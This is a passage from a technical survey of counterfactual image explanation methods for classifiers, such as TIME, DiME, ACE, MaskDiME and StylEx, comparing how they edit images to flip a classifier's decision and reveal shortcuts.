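They also try to separate the changes that affected the classifier's score from those that didn't. In one portrait, removing the smile also slightly changed the eyes and a hair clip. Their method divides the path from the original to the contrast image into small steps. For each pixel, it divides the change in the classifier's score at every step by the change in that pixel, averages the results, and multiplies by the pixel's total change. The published map highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose. But all the pixels change at once, and the formula credits each one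 with the whole change in score. If two pixels change at a steady rate, they receive the same value, even if the classifier ignores one of them. The smile map is convincing, but it doesn't show that the method can tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

### Learning a word for each class

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, represent the difference with new words added to the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Their method, TIME, also needs only the classifier's predictions. It learns an embedding for each new word and leaves the image model unchanged. One word, learned from all the training images, represents their common style. TIME then learns a word for each class, using only the images that the target classifier assigned to that class.

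To make a contrast image, TIME inverts the photograph with the words for a and removes the noise again with the words for b. At each step the model predicts the noise under both descriptions, $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_b$, and combines the two:

$$(1+w)\,\epsilon_b-w\,\epsilon_a=\epsilon_b+w\,(\epsilon_b-\epsilon_a)$$

The right-hand side shows that this is also a class-difference direction, but the model recomputes it for each image at each step. It pushes the image towards b and away from a. The flip rate for smiles was 92.9%, compared with 75.9% without the push away from a and 73.9% without the word for the common style.

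Inversion can stop before the image has become pure noise. With w = 4, going back 25 of the 50 steps changed the classifier's answer for 41% of the portraits. Going back 35 steps changed it for 92.9%, but the similarity between the new and original faces, as scored by a face-recognition network, fell from 0.86 to 0.67. TIME starts with mild settings and tries stronger ones if the classifier's answer doesn't change.

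Jeanneret and colleagues also tested TIME on a classifier that decides from street scenes whether a car should stop or drive on. TIME changed the classifier's decision on 81.8% of the images but redrew most of each scene. Turning "stop" into "drive on" removed red lights and added motion blur. Blur may well influence the classifier, but pictures taken from a moving car are often blurred, so TIME's word for "drive on" would include blur whether or not the classifier uses it.

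That problem is hard to avoid when the classifier only sorts the training images. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, the images it labels blond are almost the same ones that people label blond. Two classifiers with that accuracy, one relying on hair and the other on a shortcut, would produce similar groups and therefore similar words. Sobieski and Biecek's random changes would be more likely to distinguish them, because they produce images in which the hair and the shortcut no longer occur together.

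Their direction also did better than TIME on the same portrait classifiers. For age, its flip rate was 96.0%, compared with 89.9% for TIME, and a face-recognition network matched 99.0% of the edited faces to the original person, compared with 79.3%. Chiquier and colleagues found a much lower flip rate for TIME, 13% on butterflies, but they replaced the classifier's predictions with the true labels and so tested TIME as an image editor.

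### Removing one class and adding the other

A direction moves every image by the same vector. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the movement depend on the image. It treats a latent code as a combination of class-related information, such as which digit an image shows, and residual information, such as the handwriting.

LeapFactual, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses flow matching to learn how to turn random noise, step by step, into the code of an image of a given class, as assigned by the target classifier. The first step, lifting, runs this process backwards. Starting from the code of a 4, under the label "4", it reaches a point in the noise that keeps the handwriting but no longer specifies the digit. The second step, landing, runs the process forwards from that point under the label "9", which gives a 9 in the same handwriting. *CounterFlow* does not go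 through noise and instead moves the input itself towards the new class.

In the hair example, lifting and landing would bring back the gender cue. When two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the lift subtracts the average of a and the landing adds the average of b, so every code moves by the mean difference, (2, 1). "Class-related" here includes every statistical difference between the classes, whether or not the classifier responds to it. The flow improves on a single vector when the class distributions differ in shape or spread, because each image then gets its own shift.

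A full lift and landing replaces all the class information, which is usually more than is needed to change the classifier's prediction. LeapFactual therefore takes many small leaps, each of which lifts the code slightly and lands it under the new label, and stops when the prediction changes. On handwritten digits, the classifier gave the desired label to 98.7% of LeapFactual's images, compared with 82.8% for a search in the latent space of the same VAE. LeapFactual's digits also kept more of their original area, slant and stroke width.

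The method needs only labels, so it works for classifiers without gradients and even for human judges. Cao and colleagues used CLIP as a stand-in for a person sorting portraits into "face" and "smiling face". Five leaps changed CLIP's label for 70.6% of the portraits, and twenty leaps changed it for 99.3%.

An optional second stage continues after the flip, making each landing slightly longer than the lift before it so that the image becomes a more typical member of b. Cao and colleagues include this stage because a classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place. They trained a weak classifier on a fifth of a set of galaxy photographs, and it reached 81.1% accuracy. They then added contrast images to its training data, labelled with the class they were meant to show. Images that stopped at the flip lowered the accuracy to 79.7%, and images from the second stage raised it to 82.4%. The images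 that stopped at the flip were evidently poor examples of real galaxies, but they are more relevant for explaining the weak classifier because they show what was enough to change its prediction.

### Leaving the classifier out

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) argues that the classifier should not be used to generate the image, because following its gradients can produce changes that reflect its shortcuts and poorly calibrated confidence instead of realistic differences between healthy people and patients.

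Their method splits each scan's StyleGAN2 code into two parts that sum to the original code. The common part c should hold what both classes share, such as the anatomy of the brain, and the salient part s should hold what is specific to one class, such as a tumour. Two adversarial networks help keep the parts separate during training. One predicts the class from c, the other predicts s from c, and the method adjusts the split to make both predictions as inaccurate as possible. To add a tumour to a healthy brain, the method combines the healthy brain's common part with a patient's salient part. To remove a tumour, it drops the salient part.

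The separation was good but incomplete. On brain scans, a simple classifier guessed the class correctly 95% of the time from the salient part and 58% of the time from the common part, where chance is 50%. A separate classifier assigned 94% of the swapped images to the intended class, but only 64% without the network that predicts s from c.

He and Gori compared the images with those of TIME and of three diffusion methods that follow the classifier's gradients: DiME, FastDiME and ACE (from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*).

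| Method | Adding a tumour: FID | Flip rate | Removing a tumour: FID | Flip rate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 38.6 | 97.7% | 39.4 | 89.5% | 21 |
| DiME | 38.4 | 94.7% | 48.8 | 74.1% | 294 |
| FastDiME | 32.4 | 90.5% | 51.4 | 69.6% | 16 |
| TIME | 76.7 | 38.9% | 88.7 | 34.1% | 18 |
| He and Gori | 27.5 | 95.3% | 37.5 | 91.4% | 0.25 |

Their images were the most realistic in both directions and the fastest to make, and they flipped the classifier's decision about as often as ACE's did. ACE changed the pixels much less, by 0.003 on average when adding a tumour, compared with 0.021 for theirs.

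An obvious objection is that these images no longer explain a classifier, because, like CycleGAN's, they would be the same for a classifier that detects tumours and one that relies on a shortcut. Jeanneret and colleagues had made a similar objection to methods that look for biases in a dataset, which in their view don't investigate what a model has learned. The high flip rate isn't evidence against the first objection, because any accurate classifier should respond to a change as large and obvious as a tumour.

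Leaving out the classifier keeps its biases out of the images, but the biases of the data remain. The common part must contain no information about the class, so anything that differs between the two sets of scans must go into the salient part. If the patients' scans came from a different machine, the salient part would include that machine's grain as well as the tumour. When the separation succeeds, the common parts have the same average in both classes, so swapping the salient parts amounts, on average, to adding the difference between the class means.

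He and Gori acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, the data don't determine a unique split and the method can't discover causes, and they say the same of the methods they compare it with. Their images are still useful for testing a classifier. About one in twenty added tumours left the classifier's answer unchanged, and a radiologist could check those scans to see whether the generator had drawn an unrealistic tumour or the classifier had missed a realistic one.

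## Steering a diffusion model with the classifier's gradients

TIME needs only the target classifier's predictions. If the classifier's gradients are also available, they can steer a diffusion model at every denoising step as it edits a particular photograph. Most methods that do this use a diffusion model trained on unlabeled images. The model can generate both monarchs and viceroys, but only the classifier's gradients push the image from one to the other. This partly answers the objection that CycleGAN's images depend only on the data. The same diffusion model can also be used with every classifier of the same kind of image, whereas StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier.

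### Guided denoising

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced an early method of this kind, called DiME. It mixes the photograph $x_0$ with noise but stops well short of pure noise. With a sampler of 200 steps, DiME goes up to step 60, which hides fine detail and preserves the overall structure. Then it removes the noise again. In an ordinary denoising step, the network predicts a mean $\mu(x_t)$ and a covariance $\Sigma(x_t)$, and the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from that normal distribution. Guidance shifts the mean:

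$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x_t)-\Sigma(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}L,\ \Sigma(x_t)\big)$$

$$L=-\lambda_c\log p(b\mid\hat x)+\lambda_d\,d(\hat x,x_0)$$

Here $\hat x$ is a clean version of the noisy image $x_t$. The first term of the loss falls as the classifier's probability for b rises, and the second penalises distance from the photograph. DiME starts with $\lambda_c=8$. If the classifier does not label the finished image b, DiME starts over with 10, and then with 15 if that also fails. If 15 fails too, the attempt counts as a failure.

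The formula follows from Bayes' rule, by which $\log p(x\mid b)$ equals $\log p(x)+\log p(b\mid x)$ plus a constant. The diffusion model supplies the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which makes the picture realistic, and the classifier supplies the gradient of $\log p(b\mid x)$.

### Why the gradient misleads

An ordinary classifier is trained on clean photographs, so its output and gradient mean little for an image that is still noisy halfway through denoising. Classifier guidance originally avoided this problem by using a classifier trained on noisy images. That works for generating images, but the resulting contrast image would explain the noise-trained classifier rather than the one being studied.

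Even when the classifier receives a clean image, its gradient tends to produce an adversarial change. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) steered a diffusion model with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, giving the classifier a denoised estimate of the image at each step. When they tried to turn a ringlet butterfly into a monarch, the picture hardly changed, yet the probability of "monarch" reached 0.47. The same happened when they tried to turn a ladybug into a weevil, and the probability of "weevil" reached 0.99.

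Once the classifier's answer has flipped, further changes in its output can barely lower the loss, so guidance fades whether or not anything meaningful in the image has changed. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) attribute most of the failures they saw, in their own method and in others, to this fading.

### Getting a clean image at every step

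At every step of the main run, DiME denoises the current picture all the way to a clean image, without guidance, and computes the classifier's gradient on that image. It uses the gradient for one guided step, then repeats the procedure from the new noisy picture. With 60 steps in the main run, these extra denoising runs take 59, 58, 57 steps and so on, or 1,770 in total.

The gradient at the clean image still has to be converted into a gradient at the noisy one. An exact conversion would backpropagate through the whole inner run, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead solve the noise-mixing formula for the clean image, with ε held fixed, which gives

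$$\nabla_{x_t}L\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{\hat x}L.$$

DiME's portraits were far more realistic than those of earlier methods. When it changed smiles on CelebA, its FID was 3.17, compared with 35.8 for progressive exaggeration. A face-recognition network matched 98.3% of DiME's faces to the original person, compared with 85.3% for progressive exaggeration.

Weng and colleagues' method, FastDiME, drops the inner runs. The diffusion network already predicts the noise in $x_t$, so one can subtract it in a single step:

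$$\hat x=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This estimate approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it is blurry while there is still a lot of noise. If the noise hides the hind wing and half of the possible butterflies have a black line there, the average has a faint grey line that no real butterfly has. Weng and colleagues consider averaging an advantage, because DiME's inner runs are random and their gradients are noisier. In their two-dimensional toy example, using the average led to the other class more directly.

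On 1,000 portraits, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes and FastDiME took 46 minutes. FastDiME flipped 99.0% of smiles and DiME 97.2%, though FastDiME's FID was slightly worse, at 4.18. (Weng and colleagues also say that DiME backpropagates through the whole diffusion process, but the shortcut above avoids this. The inner runs themselves take the time.)

The single-step estimate may be less reliable than it appears from these figures. When Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) replaced DiME's inner runs with it in *MaskDiME*, the flip rate fell to 55.2% and FID rose to 95.8. FastDiME also restricts its changes to part of the image, which keeps the rest realistic, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 55% and 99%. Multiplying the guidance by eight raised the flip rate to 100% and lowered FID to 15.9, but the images had visible artefacts.

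### Filtering out adversarial changes

#### A second classifier

Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, brings in a second classifier, one trained to resist adversarial changes. Its gradients correspond to visible features of a class. DVCE takes this robust classifier's gradient w and moves it to within 30° of the target classifier's gradient v. If w is already that close, it stays as it is. Otherwise the new direction is

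$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}\approx 0.87\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+0.5\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of w at right angles to v. Since u is never more than 30° from v, a small enough step along it always raises the target classifier's probability for b. With this correction, the ringlet turned into a convincing monarch, with a probability of 0.98.

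DVCE also scales the gradients of the classifier term and the distance term to length one before combining them, so the same two weights work for every image and classifier. Without this scaling, the weights may need retuning. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* reports that DiME's default settings changed the classifier's decision on only 41% of the portraits in CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA, and that a larger weight on the loss raised this to 97%.

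A viewer can't tell which classifier a change came from. The target classifier's gradient makes up the larger part of u, but it is also noisier, and a diffusion model removes noise. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested DVCE on a random classifier, whose gradients carry no information about any class. The robust classifier still supplied meaningful directions, which the paper calls undesirable. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, also found that the second classifier influenced DVCE's images. If the target classifier relied on willow leaves and the robust one on the wing, the contrast image could show a black line that the target classifier ignores.

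Augustin and colleagues used DVCE to compare three ImageNet classifiers and concluded that all three relied mainly on roofs and towers to tell churches from stupas. But all three sets of images were generated with the help of the same robust classifier, which could explain some of the agreement. DiG-IN, a 2024 method from Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, also uses diffusion guidance to show differences between classifiers.

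#### A diffusion model in front of the classifier

ACE, the method from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, goes back to searching over pixels but puts a filter between the image and the classifier. The filter $F$ adds a little noise, for example 5 steps out of 50, and removes it again with a diffusion model. ACE then searches for

$$\min_{x'}\ -\log p\big(b\mid F(x')\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x_0).$$

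The filter removes most fine adversarial noise, so the search has to find changes that survive it. The target classifier's weights stay fixed. Each of the 50 search steps backpropagates through the filter, and Weng and colleagues found that ACE used about eight times as much memory as DiME, though it finished in 2 hours and 18 minutes.

A filter that removes fine patterns also removes fine details that are really in the images. If a classifier has learned to recognise the grain of a particular camera, ACE is likely to miss it and change something else that also changes the predicted class.

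#### Working in a compressed space

Farid and colleagues' method, LDCE, moves the whole procedure into the latent space of an autoencoder, where a 256 by 256 image typically takes about 4,000 numbers. They still needed a diffusion model in this space, because following the classifier's gradient directly produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes.

LDCE also filters the classifier's gradient, using a method called consensus guidance. Its diffusion model accepts a class name or a text, so it can predict the noise with and without the description of b. The difference $\epsilon_b-\epsilon$ shows how the diffusion model itself would make the picture more like b, much as in TIME. LDCE divides the latent image into patches, measures the angle between this difference and the classifier's gradient in each patch, and sets the gradient to zero where the angle is too large.

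Unlike DVCE's second classifier, this filter can only remove parts of the target classifier's gradient, but those can include the parts that matter for the explanation. If the diffusion model does not associate viceroys with willow leaves, for example, the filter may discard the patches that would have shown a biased classifier's reliance on the leaves.

### Limiting the edited region

Guidance alone tends to change more of the image than it needs to. Guiding a face toward a smile may also alter the hair, and the viewer can't tell whether the hair affected the classifier's decision. Most methods therefore use a mask, as ExplainGAN does, and reset everything outside it to the original image.

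ACE makes its mask after the search, from the pixels that changed most, and then redraws the masked region to fit the untouched surroundings. Weng and colleagues point out that the label could change back, because the classifier does not guide the redrawing. FastDiME builds its mask during denoising, from the difference between the current clean estimate and the photograph. Both masks are based on where the image has changed, so they will also include accidental changes.

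One can also fix the region to edit in advance. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) takes the region from a heat map for the source class, a. RCSB (Sobieski, Biecek and others, 2025) also works within a fixed region. A heat map for a marks what supports a, so if b differs by something that is missing from the picture, the missing part may belong outside the marked region.

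MaskDiME computes a new mask at every step from the classifier's gradient. The mask selects the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients for smiles, and 10% for most other tasks. A second, smaller mask inside the first limits changes to the clean estimate. Guo and colleagues found that with a single mask, the classifier's gradient weakened towards the end of the run and the terms that pull the image back to the original dominated. The table shows how each part of the method affected the results for smiles on CelebA.

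| Version | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 |
| Single-step estimate in place of inner runs | 55.2% | 95.8 |
| Guidance multiplied by eight | 100% | 15.9 |
| With a fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 |
| With a mask that changes at every step | 100% | 0.71 |
| With the second, smaller mask | 100% | 0.71 |

Some of the improvement in FID is automatic, because a picture whose pixels are mostly copied from a real photograph will be statistically similar to real photographs. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed this in their work on ACE and introduced sFID, a variant that compares the contrast images with photographs other than their originals. MaskDiME had an sFID of 3.29 and DiME 4.89, a much smaller gap than in FID.

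Documents are a harder case, because the difference between a letter and a form may lie in the layout of the whole page. *DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) lets the diffusion model change everything, then restores the original patches where the changes don't matter for the new label, so no one has to guess in advance where the difference lies.

In the other methods, the size of the region is partly the researchers' choice. A 5% mask on a 256 by 256 portrait covers about 3,300 pixels, roughly the area of a 57 by 57 square. If the classifier's answer flips when only the mouth changes, then changing the mouth is enough to flip it, but the classifier may still use the background, which the method wasn't free to change. A small mask could therefore hide the kind of spread-out shortcut that contrast images are supposed to reveal.

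### Two alternatives to the denoising path

The group behind MaskDiME published two further methods later in 2026, and both leave the usual denoising steps behind.

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *FiRe* that a changing noise level makes edits hard to control. When there is a lot of noise, almost anything can change, including things that shouldn't, and when there is little, the image can no longer change enough. FiRe therefore keeps the noise at one level, using a mix of 60% photograph and 40% noise. It adjusts this noisy image up to 15 times by following the classifier's gradient. After each adjustment, a network trained to denoise in one step produces a clean image for the classifier to evaluate. The mask only grows, so an area with a half-finished change stays in it when the gradient moves elsewhere.

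FiRe stops as soon as the probability of b reaches 0.85. On smiles in CelebA-HQ, stopping early improved FID from 3.47 to 1.98 and left the flip rate at 99.9%. The gap between fixed and falling noise is smaller than one would expect from the paper's argument. Without the masks and other controls, 95.2% of smiles flipped with fixed noise and 90.3% with noise that fell along the denoising path.

CLEAR, from Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, works in a compressed latent space with flow matching. At each moment the flow has a velocity v, the direction that leads to a realistic image, and the classifier adds a push u towards b. When the two point in partly opposite directions, CLEAR splits u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the first:

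$$\hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\{1,\,-2\cos(u,v)\}$$

If the angle between u and v is 96°, the cosine is about −0.1, so CLEAR keeps about 80% of the opposing part. On the tasks in the paper it kept between 83% and 89%, which would correspond to typical angles of 93° to 95°, so the classifier's push is nearly at right angles to the flow most of the time. How CLEAR treated the small opposing part still affected the results. For smiles, keeping all of it gave an FID of 4.47, and removing all of it gave 3.66 but lowered the flip rate to 95.6%. Weakening it in proportion gave an FID of 2.18 and a flip rate of 99.6%.

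Decoding from the compressed space can change parts of the image outside the mask, so CLEAR finishes by copying the photograph's original pixels back into those areas.

### How the methods compare

Several of these papers used the same test images and classifiers, but copied many results from one another instead of rerunning every method. The table covers adding and removing smiles in CelebA-HQ, and changing sorrel horses to zebras and zebras to sorrel horses in ImageNet. Similarity compares a neural network's features for the original and contrast images, and is 1 when the features are identical. A lower sFID means more realistic images.

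| Method | Smiles: flip rate | Similarity | sFID | Sorrel and zebra: flip rate | Similarity | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 0.67 | 27.7 | 0% | 0.19 | 243.2 |
| FastDiME | – | – | – | 14.0% | 0.22 | 103.5 |
| DVCE | – | – | – | 57.8% | 0.62 | 43.9 |
| ACE | 95.0% | 0.89 | 20.2 | 47.0% | 0.92 | 122.7 |
| LDCE (text version) | – | 0.76 | 25.8 | 81.0% | 0.71 | 107.2 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 0.93 | 20.0 | 94.7% | 0.88 | 16.2 |
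| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 0.94 | 18.1 | 99.7% | 0.94 | 39.7 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 0.93 | 17.9 | – | – | – |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 0.94 | 17.4 | 99.9% | 0.96 | 31.3 |

The best methods now perform about equally well on the smile task, but they still differ on horses and zebras, because the stripes have to cover the whole animal and the classifier has a thousand classes. DiME failed on every horse and zebra image, though better settings might have helped, since it had needed adjusting even between two sets of portraits. RCSB made by far the most realistic zebras, while MaskDiME and CLEAR changed the classifier's decision on more images and stayed closer to the originals.

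ACE's 95.0% success rate looks like a misreading. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* reports only that the rate was at least 95%, but later tables give exactly 95.0% for every CelebA-HQ entry. On the smaller CelebA portraits, Weng and colleagues measured 97.6% for smiles with the version of ACE in the table and 84.3% with another version, so ACE doesn't always reach 95%.

Access to the classifier's gradients helps a lot on complicated scenes. On the street scenes that TIME mostly redrew, MaskDiME flipped every decision and had a similarity of 0.99, compared with TIME's 0.77.

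The papers measured running time on different hardware, so speed comparisons are reliable only within one paper. Guo and colleagues found MaskDiME more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME. FiRe took 6.4 minutes for 1,000 CelebA portraits, about a third of MaskDiME's time, and CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME on the larger portraits of CelebA-HQ.

FiRe's figure does not include the time spent training its one-step network, which took 20.4 hours on four processors for CelebA. The other methods could reuse an existing diffusion model. FiRe saves about 13 minutes per 1,000 images compared with MaskDiME, so it would take roughly 96,000 images to make up the training time. For a new kind of image, every method would need some training first.

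### Choosing the contrast class on ImageNet

When a classifier has a thousand classes rather than two, researchers have to choose which one to use as the contrast class. Augustin and colleagues take classes close to the source class in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. Farid and colleagues draw one at random from the four nearest in WordNet. For pet breeds and flower species, they instead draw from the five classes whose pictures are most similar. The later comparisons use three pairs chosen because they look alike: sorrel and zebra, Persian and Egyptian cat, and cougar and cheetah.

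Classes that are close in meaning don't always look alike. One of Farid and colleagues' examples turns a photograph of an alp into a coral reef. Both are natural formations, but little of a mountain can remain in a picture of a reef. Choosing class b by its closeness in WordNet would also probably not pair "screwdriver" with "syringe", the two classes the classifier scored similarly, because a screwdriver's nearest neighbours there are likely to be other hand tools. The class with the second-highest score, which Feghahati and colleagues used for digits, is often a more natural choice for explaining a particular decision.

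Pairs of very different classes make poor explanations even when the method works perfectly. Turning a chair into a dog means changing the whole image, as Feghahati and colleagues pointed out, so the viewer can't tell which changes the classifier needed. Almost any photograph of a dog would be as informative. When a tabby is turned into a Persian cat, its pose, its eyes and the sofa it sits on can stay the same, which leaves few enough changes for a person to consider one by one. Augustin and colleagues make a similar criticism of some earlier methods, which produced realistic pictures that had too little in common with the originals to give much insight.

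The mask sizes reflect this too. CLEAR allows 5% of the picture to change for a smile, 12% for age and 30% for the ImageNet pairs. For a chair and a dog, the mask would have to be so large that it would hardly restrict what changes.

### Third classes

The standard loss in these methods uses only the probability of b, and none of the methods adds constraints like those of CDeepEx, which keep every other class below both a and b. Still, minimizing $-\log p(b)$ gives some protection against a third class overtaking b, because softmax probabilities sum to one and raising $p(b)$ lowers the total for the other classes. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of another class k is $p(k)$, so the search pushes hardest against whichever other class is currently most probable. If b ends up with a probability above one half, no third class can be ahead of it.

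The drawback of this protection is that some of the changes in the final picture may explain "why not c?", and the viewer has no way to tell which ones. In the earlier three-class example, the search without constraints reached a point where a and b each had a probability of 0.31 and c had 0.38. At that point, the loss raises b's score with a weight of 0.69, lowers a's with 0.31 and lowers c's with 0.38, so it pushes against c more strongly than against a.

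These methods also keep changing the image well past the point where a and b tie. In Augustin and colleagues' comparison, DVCE's images had an average probability of 0.93 for b, and at that value b's logit is at least 2.6 above every other class's. Going past the tie makes the change easier to see, but it also adds more than was needed to change the classifier's answer. FiRe's early stopping reduces the excess. A loss built on $s_a-s_b$, with a penalty on classes other than a and b, would fit the question "why a and not b?" better, and guided denoising could use it without any other change.

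### Removing one suspected shortcut

Weng and colleagues also used FastDiME in a way that avoids several of these difficulties. They steered the diffusion model with a separate classifier that detects only a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. Then they ran the classifier under suspicion on the original and edited X-rays and compared its predictions. They did not use this classifier's gradients to make the edit, and there is no particular reason to expect an adversarial change aimed at the pacemaker detector to fool a different network.

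To check the procedure, they trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts on each of three sets of X-rays. Every patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker in the first set, three quarters did in the second, and half did in the third. For the first classifier, removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. The changes were 0.14 and 0.03 for the second classifier, and at most 0.02 for the third.

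The results were weaker for chest drains, a possible shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. Even for the most biased classifier, removing a drain lowered the probability by only 0.04, although adding one raised it by 0.22. A detector can also learn features that correlate with the shortcut. If most patients with pacemakers have large hearts, steering away from "pacemaker" may shrink the heart too, and the suspected classifier would then respond to a real symptom. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the detector only on patients who had the disease and using the mask to keep the edit small.

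This procedure gives a number for one named feature, which a complete contrast image cannot do. But someone first has to suspect that the feature matters and have labelled examples of it.

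## Splitting the difference into attributes and weighing each one

A contrast image usually differs from the original in several ways at once. When a generator turns a man's portrait into one that the classifier labels "woman", the hair may grow longer, lipstick may appear and the jaw may narrow. The new label shows that these changes together were enough to alter the classifier's decision, but not which of them mattered.

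To find out how much each attribute contributes to the classifier's choice of class a over class b, one has to change each attribute separately and run the classifier again. This requires a way to edit one attribute without changing the others, and a rule for turning the classifier's outputs into a weight for each attribute.

### StylEx

StylEx, the method from *Explaining in Style*, takes its attributes from the style vectors of the StyleGAN2 generator. Linear layers convert the latent code into these vectors, and each number in them adjusts the strength of one feature in one layer. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, who named the space of these numbers StyleSpace, had found that a single number often controls a single visible property, such as whether a mouth is open.

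An ordinary StyleGAN2 may have no such number for the detail a classifier relies on. StylEx therefore trains a generator G, a discriminator and an encoder E together, and brings in the target classifier C at two points. First, the generator receives the classifier's output along with the latent code, so it reconstructs a photograph x as $x'=G(E(x),C(x))$. The style numbers are linear functions of this combined input, so some of them can vary directly with the classifier's output. Second, the training loss includes a classifier term:

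$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{reg}}+L_{\text{rec}}+L_{\text{cls}},\qquad L_{\text{cls}}=D_{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

The adversarial term keeps the images realistic, and the regularisation term comes from ordinary StyleGAN2 training. The reconstruction term compares the pixels, LPIPS features and latent codes of the photograph x and its reconstruction x′. The classifier term is lowest when the classifier gives both images the same probabilities. If a diseased leaf loses its small brown spots in reconstruction, the pixel error barely rises, but the classifier term rises sharply.

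A generator could also lower the classifier term with patterns that nobody can see. Chowdhury and colleagues ran into such invisible noise with their own decoder. But people in the StylEx user studies could mostly tell its top attributes apart by eye, so invisible patterns can't be the only way its generator lowers the term.

#### The AttFind algorithm

After training, an algorithm named AttFind looks for the style numbers that affect the classifier. To find what moves images towards a class y, it works as follows:

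1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to y.
2. For each image, raise and then lower each style number by itself, generate the new image, and record how much the logit of y changes.
3. Average these changes over the images. Ignore any number for which raising and lowering both increase the logit, because it has no consistent direction.
4. Select the number and direction with the largest average effect.
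5. Remove the images on which this edit raised the logit by more than a set threshold, since the attribute already explains them.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the remaining images, until AttFind has found the desired number of attributes or no images are left.

Without step 5, the list could fill up with attributes that all work on the same images. If pointed ears explain most of the dogs that the classifier could mistake for cats, the next round considers only the remaining dogs, for which eye shape may matter more.

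AttFind measures the logit of y by itself. For a classifier of 200 bird species, it found attributes that raise the score of "Brewer blackbird", without comparing that bird to any particular alternative. To explain why the classifier chose a and not b, one could start with images that it assigns to a, record the change in $s_b-s_a$, and keep the rest of the algorithm the same.

#### Explaining one image

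*Explaining in Style* gives two ways to choose attributes for a single photograph. One of them, independent selection, tests each attribute separately and shows those that change the classifier's output most. For one portrait that the classifier labelled "old", five attributes each changed the output considerably, and they weren't the five with the largest average effect over the whole dataset.

Subset selection looks for a set of attributes that together flip the classifier's decision. It makes the most effective change, keeps it, then adds the next most effective change to the resulting image, and repeats this until the decision flips. For one diseased leaf, three changes that each had a small effect together turned "sick" into "healthy". With ten attributes, trying every combination would take 1,024 images, whereas this search takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. However, it can miss two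 attributes that have no effect separately but a large effect together.

#### How often ten attributes are enough

"Explaining in Style" tested 1,000 random images for each classifier and counted how many changed class when up to ten attributes were changed. It also ran AttFind on a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Flipped, with the classifier in training | Flipped, without it |
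|---|---|---|
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Retinas with and without macular edema | 100% | 0% |

The plain GAN failed on retinas because the classifier labeled all the GAN's images as healthy. The signs of macular edema are small and confined to a few places, so a generator can produce realistic retinas without them. When the GAN's training included the classifier, the top attributes matched known signs of the disease.

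The classifier made almost no difference to training on faces, because glasses, hair and skin vary so much between portraits that any good generator learns to generate them.

Cats and dogs, by contrast, differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes is rarely enough to flip the classifier's decision. Changing forty flipped it for 94% of the images, but few people could use an explanation with forty parts.

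### Swapping regions between two images

Changing one attribute at a time can give the wrong answer when two attributes can each produce the same decision. Suppose a chest X-ray shows two patches of fluid, and either one would be enough for the classifier to report disease. Removing either patch alone changes almost nothing because the other is still there, so both look irrelevant when tested separately. Philosophers call an outcome with several sufficient causes overdetermined.

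*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) presents CLEAR Image, a method designed to detect such cases. It starts with an X-ray x that the classifier labels diseased and a healthy version x′ made by a GAN. It divides both images into the same regions, based mainly on where they differ. It then creates mixed images by replacing every combination of one to four regions of x with the matching regions of x′, adds random mixtures, and runs the classifier on all of them.

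Finally, it fits a logistic regression to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i m_i$$

Here p is the probability of disease, and $m_i$ is 1 if region i comes from the original X-ray and 0 if it comes from the healthy version. With two classes, the left-hand side is the logit for "diseased" minus the logit for "healthy", so $\beta_i$ estimates how much region i contributes to the classifier's score for "diseased" relative to "healthy".

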